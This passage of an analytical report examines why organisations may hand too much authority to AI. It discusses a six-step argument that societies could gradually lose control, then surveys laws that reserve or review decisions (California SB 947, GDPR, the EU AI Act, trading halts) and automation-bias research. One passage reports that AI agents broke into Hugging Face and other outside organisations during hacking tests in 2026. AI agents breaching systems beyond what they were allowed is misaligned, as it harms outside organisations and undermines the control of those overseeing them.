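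The model does not cover who has the authority to decide. A firm could replace nearly all of its workers and still require a manager to approve every decision, or it could let software make the decisions without dismissing anyone. But the incentive in the model also applies to delegation. An organisation will delegate too much if it keeps all of the savings and bears only part of the harm.

When organisations hand authority to AI, the harm comes from wrong decisions that nobody catches. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of getting AI to do a task is falling fast, while the cost of checking the result falls slowly because checking takes human time. The range of things AI can do therefore grows faster than the range people can afford to check. A firm can then profit from using systems that nobody has properly checked, because it keeps the gains while much of the risk falls on others.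 If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may lose a house, while the bank loses the interest on one loan.

Outsiders can also benefit from delegation. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the loan officers did, customers gain from a change that the bank made only to save money. Similarly, in the layoff model, competing firms would automate too little if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs. An effect on outsiders therefore doesn't by itself show that firms delegate too much. Someone has to compare the machine's errors with those of the people it replaces, and competitors in a hurry have little reason to do this carefully for anyone but themselves.

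### From single firms to a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues take these pressures much further. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI improved only gradually and no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
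2. People keep these systems on course in two ways: deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
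5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for instance, and then use the law to become wealthier.
6. If the systems all drift away from human interests, people will eventually be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Competition motivates the third step. Few people want to lose their influence, but companies and governments have competitive reasons to replace human work anyway.

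The second step has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that get most of their revenue from oil, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and so can give less weight to what citizens want. A government also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to obey. If machines did their work, that check would disappear.

The third step is weaker because it assumes that influence depends largely on work. People who no longer work can still vote, own shares and go to court. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so a government can stay accountable without relying mainly on its citizens' labour, at least if its institutions were strong beforehand. And as long as people have money, companies compete to sell them things. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a company run entirely by software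 would still have to please human customers. The economic part of the argument works only if people lose most of their income or wealth as well as their role in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues do expect wages to shrink as a share of the economy, but they accept that ownership or government payments could keep people prosperous.

The fifth step could work in either direction. If the links between systems are neutral towards human interests, as Kulveit and colleagues say, a harmful economy can corrupt a government, but a sound government can also correct a harmful economy. They reply that such a correction moves the problem elsewhere. If a state taxed AI profits to support its citizens, they would depend on the state, but it would no longer depend on them. This is a serious worry, but they would need a further argument to show that voters couldn't control such a state.

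The last step is the most speculative because it requires all the major systems to fail in much the same direction, and to keep failing after people have noticed. Kulveit and colleagues say that organisations that resist the pressure to remove people will eventually lose out to those that give in. But this doesn't hold within a country whose law makes every company keep people in charge. The country would still face foreign rivals, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind. They don't estimate how likely any of this is, so their argument is most useful as a list of what would have to go wrong.

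### What the AI companies did in 2026

AI companies are the best available test of how strong competitive pressure is, because they compete intensely and had publicly promised restraint. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the unconditional pledge in February 2026. Under its revised safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

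The pledge was about the pace of development and didn't reserve any decision for people. Still, the change is unusually direct evidence that a company's willingness to hold back depends on its rivals. If every AI company adopted the same condition, only one with a clear lead would ever have to pause, so in a close contest none would. The change shows what Anthropic's managers feared, or at least what reason they were willing to give, but it doesn't prove that the company would have lost its position by keeping the pledge.

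A few months later, both leading companies paused some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra*. After Anthropic found that its models had breached three outside organisations, it halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

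The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, covering work in which they used software tools. This bears directly on delegation because a model without tools can only give advice.

The summer pauses count against the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, and each gave up time it could have used to get ahead. But the pauses were short and partial, and they came after the harm. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the incidents of 2026 involved all the leading AI companies, so neither company was falling behind a rival that had avoided them. Both may also have been trying to avoid lawsuits or new laws. A company that can stop some work for a few weeks couldn't necessarily keep people approving every important step for years while its rivals did without them.

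The pauses are compatible with the weaker pledge. A company that refuses to promise in advance that it will stop may still stop when it sees that something has gone wrong. But outsiders can't rely on this, because the company remains free to choose differently next time.

### What holds delegation back

Delegation also has drawbacks, which sometimes lead an organisation to keep people in charge even when no promise or rule requires it. Catalini and colleagues observe that AI products first succeeded in areas where a person can check the result in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. For longer and riskier tasks, they expect customers to value firms that can verify results and insure them. They recommend that companies have people set the goal, machines do the work, and people check the outcome and take responsibility for it. If customers will pay enough for this, competition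 could favour firms that keep human approval.

It is unclear whether they will. A business buying accounting software can compare error rates and demand a guarantee, but a job applicant can't choose the employer's software and isn't the employer's customer.

Liability works on the same principle, by making the organisation pay for harm to others. It can still work when a bank uses an algorithm, because the bank pays the fine and its owners can restrict the algorithm or turn it off. Danielsson thinks liability loses much of its force with AI, because penalties, damage to reputation and the loss of a bonus don't deter an algorithm. A greater difficulty is that legal action is slow. The judgment on Robodebt came six years after the scheme began. A firm in a competitive market could take most of its more careful rivals' business before it lost in court.

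Regulators can act before the harm occurs and bind every competitor at once. But when the firms they supervise delegate, regulators may come under pressure to do the same, even though they don't compete with those firms for customers. Danielsson recommends that financial authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of the banks, and set up automated facilities that could release money before a crisis spreads. He reasons that human officials would be too slow to respond to machines.

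Less competition wouldn't always mean more careful delegation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats race dynamics and corporate indifference as separate causes of risk, because a company may accept a known danger simply for profit. Robodebt went wrong even though the Australian government had no rival in collecting welfare debts.

These restraints are strongest where an organisation's mistakes are visible and cost it money. A trading firm loses its own money when its software fails, often within minutes. People seldom discover that a bank has wrongly refused an applicant, so the bank's accounts would not show that it had delegated too much.

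## Which rules can limit what AI is allowed to decide?

When an organisation suffers little from its own mistakes, the law can give it a reason to keep people in charge of decisions. Legislators can reserve a decision for people, require a person to take part in it, or give those affected a right to an explanation and an appeal. They can also limit how fast or how widely a machine acts, make somebody liable for its mistakes, tax automation, or make organisations disclose what they have delegated. Nearly all of these rules already exist somewhere, though legislators wrote several before anyone worried about AI.

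### Reserving decisions for people

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies to public employers as well as companies. It covers simple statistical software as well as AI, if the software produces something like a score or a recommendation. If an employer relies "primarily" on such an output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

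The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example in which software reads timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. The reviewer finds from her file that she is on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the report against her. An employer that relies mainly on software to dismiss someone must tell that person so in writing and, if asked, describe the data about them that the system used.

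The law does not define "primarily", as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, and employers will probably test the word. An employer could claim that its software only informed a manager's decision, in which case it would owe the employee neither a corroborating review nor a notice. SCHUFA made much the same claim about its credit scores. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But an employee who gets no notice may never learn that there was a system.

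The reviewer may also corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. A manager who confirms that a low productivity score matches the keystroke log has arguably complied, even if keystrokes are a poor measure of the work.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $60 in a manager's time, an employer that considers only this penalty saves money on average by skipping the review whenever the chance of having to pay is below 12%. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, who enforce the law, can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, so a large employer that ignores the law risks considerably more.

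Concern about the cost to business shaped the law. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). SB 947 does not cover those decisions or protect contractors. It would not have helped Derek Mobley, whose complaint against Workday concerns hiring, and legislators removed its protections for gig workers (ITPro, *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, 2026). The law also exempts work required by federal defence or aircraft contracts, and unions can waive it in a collective agreement that protects workers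 in other ways.

California also reserves some professional judgements for humans. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. ITPro reports a similar rule against lawyers handing core work entirely to AI. These rules have an advantage over SB 947 because doctors and lawyers can lose their licences.

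The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known list of bans. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits practices such as harmfully manipulating people and indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build recognition databases. Most of these practices would be objectionable even if people made the decisions, so banning them does little to keep decisions with people.

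Two parts of Article 5 of the EU AI Act reserve a decision for humans. Nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, but the police may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime. When the police use live face recognition in public places, they may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. Detroit accepted a comparable rule for arrests after its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams.

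Fines for breaching Article 5 of the EU AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also binds foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, or whose systems produce output for use there. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Requiring a person's involvement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the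 person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Organisations that break these rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The SCHUFA judgment, case C-634/21, extended this rule to scores that largely determine a lender's decision. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so an organisation needs one of the three exceptions before it automates a decision. This reading also protects people who do not know that a machine has scored them. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception for credit scoring.

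A lender can respond to the ruling by having its officers weigh other evidence, as the rule intends, or by changing only what they write down. If the officers just add a sentence about "overall circumstances" to each refusal, a regulator would notice only by comparing scores with outcomes across many files.

Some governments have since loosened this kind of rule or tried to. Britain, which had kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, passed a law in 2025 that allows most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation informs people and offers them human intervention and a way to contest the result. It kept the stricter rule mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let organisations use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

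Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. A related article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

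These rules do not require a person to approve every decision. A bank could let software refuse loans while an officer watched, and still satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, although the GDPR might forbid the arrangement. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

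These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review). A private company's system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to launch early. The delay fits a pattern described in *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025), which found that the United States, the EU and China had all begun to soften their rules since 2024 in favour of innovation, although they had started from quite different ideas of the problem.

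Providers can also argue that their system isn't high-risk because it performs only a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The SCHUFA case raised the same question, but under the Act this argument fails for credit scores, because a system on its high-risk list that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

For weapons, the main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, so a commander who chooses the area, the type of target and the duration of an attack might satisfy it without seeing any individual target. Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves must generally pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before the forces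 receive them. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

The directive binds only the US military, and as an internal policy it is easier to change than a statute. The department must notify Congress of changes within 30 days but doesn't need its consent. The reviews are a fairly light burden because they take place once per type of weapon and don't slow down individual attacks. For the same reason, they offer little assurance about any particular decision to fire.

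### Explanations and appeals

The law can let people affected by an AI decision ask for a human to review it, instead of requiring human involvement in every case. A right to an explanation helps them see whether the decision was wrong, and a right to appeal to a human gives them a way to have it changed.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the CJEU explained what this requires in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment cast doubt on her finances. The court held that the agency must explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Showing her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her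 a complex formula would not. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much she may see. SCHUFA could no longer end such a dispute just by citing trade secrecy, as it did with OQ.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, but the duties for those systems don't begin until December 2027. American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or software made the decision. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will apply to many businesses that let software make significant decisions in fields such as lending, housing and employment. These businesses will have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules also cover independent contractors, so they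 fill part of the gap that SB 947 leaves.

Reviewing decisions only on appeal takes much less staff time than reviewing all of them. Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 loans a year and an officer needs half an hour to review each refusal. Reviewing them all would take 5,000 hours. If 2% of the applicants appeal, that falls to 100 hours. But if 500 of the refusals were wrong, and wrongly refused applicants appeal no more often than others, the appeals will correct at most ten of them. Good explanations could raise that number by showing applicants which refusals are worth contesting.

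An organisation can comply with the letter of these rights and still frustrate their purpose. It can give a reason that is true but useless, such as "insufficient credit history", or send the appeal to an officer who sees only the original score. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a stronger rule requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people. This would help with appeals, but it might exclude some of the most accurate systems, which could be a serious loss in fields such as medicine.

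### Limits on speed and scope

Financial markets provide the best-tested example of slowing machines down. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. According to an investigation by two US regulators, a large investor had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts (agreements tied to the future level of a share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm's selling rate depended on trading volume, not on price or time, so it sold faster as panic pushed the volume up. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same investor had earlier needed more than five hours to sell a similar amount using both manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account.

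Other firms' trading programs began rapidly trading the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures exchange's safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for a while, some to a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

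The five-second pause was too short for most traders to work out what was happening. It probably helped because it interrupted the programs' reactions to one another and gave buyers time to return. A speed limit can therefore be useful even if nobody makes a decision during the delay.

US regulators then introduced trading pauses for individual shares. Since 2013, trades in a large company's shares have generally had to stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the share is stuck at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, falls by 7% in a day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020. Trading resumed each time, though on 16 March prices fell much further after the halt.

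Badly designed trading halts can do harm. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in 471 American shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the markets closed, which brought the closure on sooner. The rule shut the markets twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities then suspended it.

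Pre-trade controls stop a suspicious order before it reaches the exchange. Since July 2011, American brokers have had to maintain automatic checks that block orders that exceed set financial limits or look like mistakes. A year after this rule took effect, Knight Capital's faulty software sent out its four million orders. The regulator found that Knight's checks were inadequate and fined it $12 million. The fine was small compared with the $460 million Knight had already lost, so the threat of a fine can hardly have been the main reason to be careful.

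A rule could let a bank's software approve loans of up to €5,000 and send larger ones to an officer, although the bank could evade the limit by splitting a €20,000 loan into four. Legislators could set similar limits on AI's decisions outside finance. Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting AI's autonomy in specific fields and restricting its participation in markets. A cap on computing power would also slow AI systems, if outsiders could check that it was being followed.

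Trading halts work in large part because every order in a share passes through a small number of exchanges and trading venues, which can stop all of them at once. The halt applies to foreign traders too, so no trader gains by refusing to slow down. Loan decisions don't pass through a common point where they could all be stopped, and the decisions of two armies at war certainly don't.

### Liability and legal personality

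Under liability rules, lawmakers do not have to list which decisions AI may make, and an organisation that delegates carefully pays little. But these rules depend on someone noticing the harm, proving its cause and finding a defendant who can pay.

Organisations have already tried to blame AI for their mistakes. After its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the customer about C$800, including interest and fees. Since January 2026, Californian law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

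In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect caused the harm. Courts may presume the defect or its role in the harm where technical complexity makes either too difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, such as those caused by a wrongly refused loan. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over other harms from AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

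Liability would be a much weaker limit if an AI system could be the defendant. A company could assign a risky decision to a system with legal personality and almost no money, leaving victims with nobody worth suing. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", but by 2020 Parliament had concluded that AI needed no legal personality. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. These laws place almost no burden on businesses today, since a company can use AI without making it a legal person.

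An AI could control property even if the law doesn't recognise it as a person. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow an algorithm's instructions, and then leave it without any members. The company would legally own the property, and the software would decide what the company did. It is uncertain whether courts would accept such a company. A legislature worried about this could require every company to have a human owner or director who is accountable for it.

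In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers what happens if nobody can tell who owns the software. He imagines a newsletter that automatically collects articles, sends itself to subscribers and receives payments. It could keep running even if the record of its owner disappeared. An ownerless tax-filing service could avoid tax on its income and undercut its competitors, so people might hide their ownership. Kulveit and colleagues propose restricting AI's ownership of assets, but this would not by itself provide anyone to tax or sue.

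Fagan would therefore give every system an owner. If investigators can trace the software to its creator, it belongs to the creator. If they can't, it goes to the first person who gains control of it, and the government offers a bounty if the software isn't worth capturing without one. The bounty could work for a newsletter, but it seems dangerous for a harmful system, because it rewards people for breaking into software and leaves the successful intruder in charge of it.

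### Taxes on automation

Competing firms may automate too much because each one ignores the sales its rivals lose when displaced workers spend less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated task by the amount its rivals lose. In their model, this is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), where *ℓ* is the total sales lost per automated task and *N* is the number of firms.

The tax would prevent only the automation that costs the industry more than it saves. In the earlier example of ten firms, automating a task saved a firm $20 and cost the industry $35 in sales, including $3.50 of the firm's own. The tax would equal the $31.50 lost by the other firms. The firm would then lose $15 by automating the task, so it would keep the worker. If AI became much cheaper and the saving rose to $70, the firm would still gain $35 after tax and would automate.

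Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that several popular alternatives don't correct the incentive. A universal basic income supports displaced workers, and a tax on capital income takes a share of the owners' profits, but neither changes which choice is more profitable for the firm. Retraining helps somewhat. If displaced workers recovered $60 of the $100 they lost instead of $30, the industry would lose $20 in sales per task, and the tax could fall to $18. The government could use the tax revenue to fund retraining, so the tax might gradually shrink.

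However, the tax is a poor way to limit delegation. A bank that automated its paperwork but kept officers to approve loans would pay for every job it cut, while a bank that let software decide every loan but kept its officers to talk to customers might pay nothing. A legislature could instead tax each decision that takes effect without human approval, but banks would then have a reason to pay clerks to approve the software's decisions without reviewing them.

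The tax authority would also need to know how many tasks each firm had automated and how much income the displaced workers had actually lost. There is little experience to draw on, since South Korea's 2017 "robot tax", often described as the world's first, only reduced a tax deduction for investment in automation. A firm facing a substantial tax might move the work abroad or lose business to foreign rivals.

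Kulveit and colleagues would tax revenue generated by AI progressively, partly to redistribute income and partly to subsidise human participation in important fields. A subsidy for human loan officers, for example, would not require anyone to count automated tasks. It would reduce the cost disadvantage of a bank that keeps them, but it would not reduce the time they take.

### Registration and reporting

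Disclosure rules let organisations delegate decisions to AI, but allow others to see that they have done so. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, most of it open to the public. In California, employers with at least 75 staff must already give 60 days' notice before they lay off 50 or more people within a month, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. From 1 January 2027, a new law, SB 951, will require more detail when a layoff is caused wholly or substantially by AI or other automation. The notice must state that the layoff is for "a technology displacement" and name the job functions and the type of technology, as the National Law Review explains. These notices will record lost jobs, but won't show who makes the decisions afterwards.

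Existing registers show how easily such duties fail. Only 5% of the AI systems that Dutch government bodies had reported using appeared in the country's public register, according to Mark and Morison, and Britain's central register remained sparse years after its launch. Agencies sometimes have a defensible reason for secrecy. France's family benefits agency at first refused to release the code it used to score claimants, arguing that this would help fraudsters. But OQ's experience suggests that outsiders can hardly challenge a system without knowing anything about how it works. Confidential reports to a regulator would partly address the concern about fraud.

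Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set up a task force to quickly write a standard for disclosing what AI companies have handed over to AI agents. The companies would report confidentially to the government, publish the information in the safety reports that California and New York require, or do both. Outside assessors or government officials would check the reports. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report how far AI has automated their research.

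The most important disclosure would be each company's list of reserved decisions. Pistillo and colleagues suggest reserving decisions such as whether to approve a costly training run, release a model, weaken the oversight of AI agents, or pause development.

The standard would not require a company to reserve any decisions for people, so a company could comply by publishing an empty list. But the lists would let journalists, investors and legislators compare companies, and a legislature could later make some entries compulsory. Governments would also need this information to use emergency powers sensibly. Two bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give such powers to the secretaries of commerce and homeland security respectively. Reporting costs little compared with the other rules and could begin before legislators agree which decisions people should keep.

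### How the rules compare

Nobody has measured the seven kinds of rule on a common scale, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Rule | Burden on the user | Ease of checking | Exposure to foreign competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions | High, because people must take every such decision | Hard, since a signature doesn't show who really decided | Low for local matters such as dismissals, high for AI research and war |
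| Required human involvement | High if a person approves each case, moderate if a person supervises | Easy to check the design of the system, hard to check how people use it | Much the same as for reserved decisions |
| Explanation and appeal | Low to moderate, depending on how many people use the right | Fairly easy, because the person affected knows whether she got an answer | Low |
| Limits on speed and scope | Low in normal times if only extreme events trigger them | Easy on an exchange, hard elsewhere | Low on a shared exchange, very high in war |
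| Liability and no legal personality | Low until harm occurs, apart from insurance and precautions | Only after the harm, and only if someone notices it | Moderate, because foreign suppliers may be hard to sue |
| Taxes on automation | As high as the legislature sets them | Hard, because someone must count automated tasks | High where work can move abroad |
| Registration and reporting | Low | Easy to see whether a report exists, hard to see whether it is true | Low, unless reports reveal secrets to rivals |

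The rules that do most to keep a decision with a person are also among the hardest to check. An inspector can confirm that SB 947's notices were sent, but can less easily confirm that the reviewer considered anything. Combining rules helps, as in SB 947, which includes a ban, a notice requirement and a right to request data. Some dismissed employees will therefore be able to challenge a reviewer who missed their protected leave.

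Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with the value it sacrifices. The disputes over SCHUFA's scores and the word "primarily" support this view, as do the postponed dates of the AI Act. But American trading halts have lasted since 2010 because they sacrifice little value on an ordinary day and protect the traders they restrain. Legislators who want a limit to last should therefore consider how much value it sacrifices as carefully as how strict it is. Kulveit and colleagues would also encourage cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough. Such norms could matter where the law is easy to evade, since customers who discover that a bank falsely claims to have humans make its decisions can leave.

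Kulveit and colleagues also argue that these limits will be much less effective unless many countries adopt them. How true this is depends on where a decision takes effect. A foreign company that dismisses staff in California has to obey SB 947 like any local employer. But if a foreign AI company lets its agents approve training runs abroad, Californian or European law generally doesn't apply to those decisions.

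## Does a required human decision-maker keep the decision human?

California's SB 947, Europe's restriction on automated decisions and the Pentagon's weapons directive all depend on a person who approves, reviews or supervises what a machine does. Researchers have found that people sometimes accept whatever the machine recommends, which leaves the decision to the machine, and sometimes overrule it when it is right, which makes the decision human but worse. A rule that requires only a person's presence therefore guarantees very little. It is harder to say what a rule should require instead, partly because many of the experiments tested members of the public rather than judges or loan officers.

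### Why reviewers defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output less carefully. A loan officer may miss a bad loan because the software raised no alert, or refuse a loan on the software's advice even though the customer's file contradicts it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that experts make these errors too, and that training and explicit instructions to verify the system don't eliminate them.

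Attention explains much of this. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, that attributed people's reliance on automated advice to how they divide their attention. An officer with a hundred files checks most carefully where she expects errors, so she gives less scrutiny to software that has been right all morning.

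*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two further effects. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. Approval fatigue sets in when an AI agent asks for permission to continue so often that the user stops paying attention to what she is approving.

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what it is doing at any moment, so they are less able to step in when it fails. For example, if software handles every ordinary loan, the loan officer sees only the unusual ones and loses the regular experience with ordinary files that taught her to recognise an unusual one.

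People can also trust machines too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement even when the evidence clearly shows that the algorithm is more accurate. An officer who often departs from the score may therefore still be a poor reviewer, because she may be rejecting accurate scores and accepting inaccurate ones.

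### What the experiments found

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read profiles of 25 real American defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each would be rearrested or miss a court date. A randomly chosen group also saw a prediction from a statistical model like those used in American courts.

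Each estimate's score was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% scored 0.91 if the outcome was 0 and 0.51 if it was 1. More accurate participants earned larger bonuses, up to $2.

People without the model's prediction averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the model alone scored 0.807. People who had the prediction therefore gained only about three-fifths of the improvement they could have had by copying it. Fewer than one in four did better than the model. Participants who were more confident tended to be less accurate, and they couldn't tell how accurate the model was.

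Participants also responded to the model differently depending on the defendant's race. When it predicted a higher risk than people had estimated without it, participants moved 68% of the way towards its figure for Black defendants but only 54% for white defendants. The model did not use race, so this disparity came from the participants.

Later in 2019, Green and Chen repeated the test in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. They varied how they presented the model's prediction to participants.

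| What participants saw | Average score, defendants | Average score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The prediction with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The prediction after they had made their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The prediction, then the true outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the model's under any of these arrangements. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on a reviewer to know when to overrule the software.

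However, the scores are weaker evidence about professionals. About 32% of the defendants in the sample and 26% of the borrowers turned out badly. Someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.78 on the defendants and 0.81 on the loans, slightly better than the people who saw the prediction with the case. Some of the model's advantage may therefore have come from avoiding extreme guesses, which an experienced loan officer might also have learned to do. Participants in the loan task also saw only the seven facts that the model used, whereas a real officer can find out more, for example by telephoning the applicant's employer.

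Other research partly supports these doubts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of specialists doing tasks close to their real work found much weaker bias or none, which suggests that people check an AI's output better when they know the subject and care about the result. But a bank can remove that advantage by rewarding its officers for the number of files they close.

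### Judges, police officers and caseworkers

Studies of officials at work have found that they sometimes defer too little to algorithms, as well as too much. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score when deciding whom to release before trial. Green and Chen report that the score recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share that judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. The judges were clearly still making the decisions, but they largely defeated the purpose of introducing the score.

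Police in London deferred far more. Green cites a 2020 study of live face recognition by Fussey and Murray, in which officers judged the system's matches correct about three times as often as the matches really were correct. The Detroit officers who arrested Robert Williams also accepted a wrong match.

The best counter-example is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use a screening score to help decide which families to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Perhaps staff who knew something about the family could recognise an absurd score, whereas a police officer comparing two faces has little besides the images.

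A score can also influence an official who neither accepts nor rejects it. In another experiment by Green and Chen, reported by Government Technology, participants who used risk scores gave more weight to the risk of rearrest or a missed court date, apparently without noticing the change. Black defendants fared worse as a result. Counting overrides would not reveal this, because the tool had changed what participants considered important in the decision.

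### Supervising AI agents

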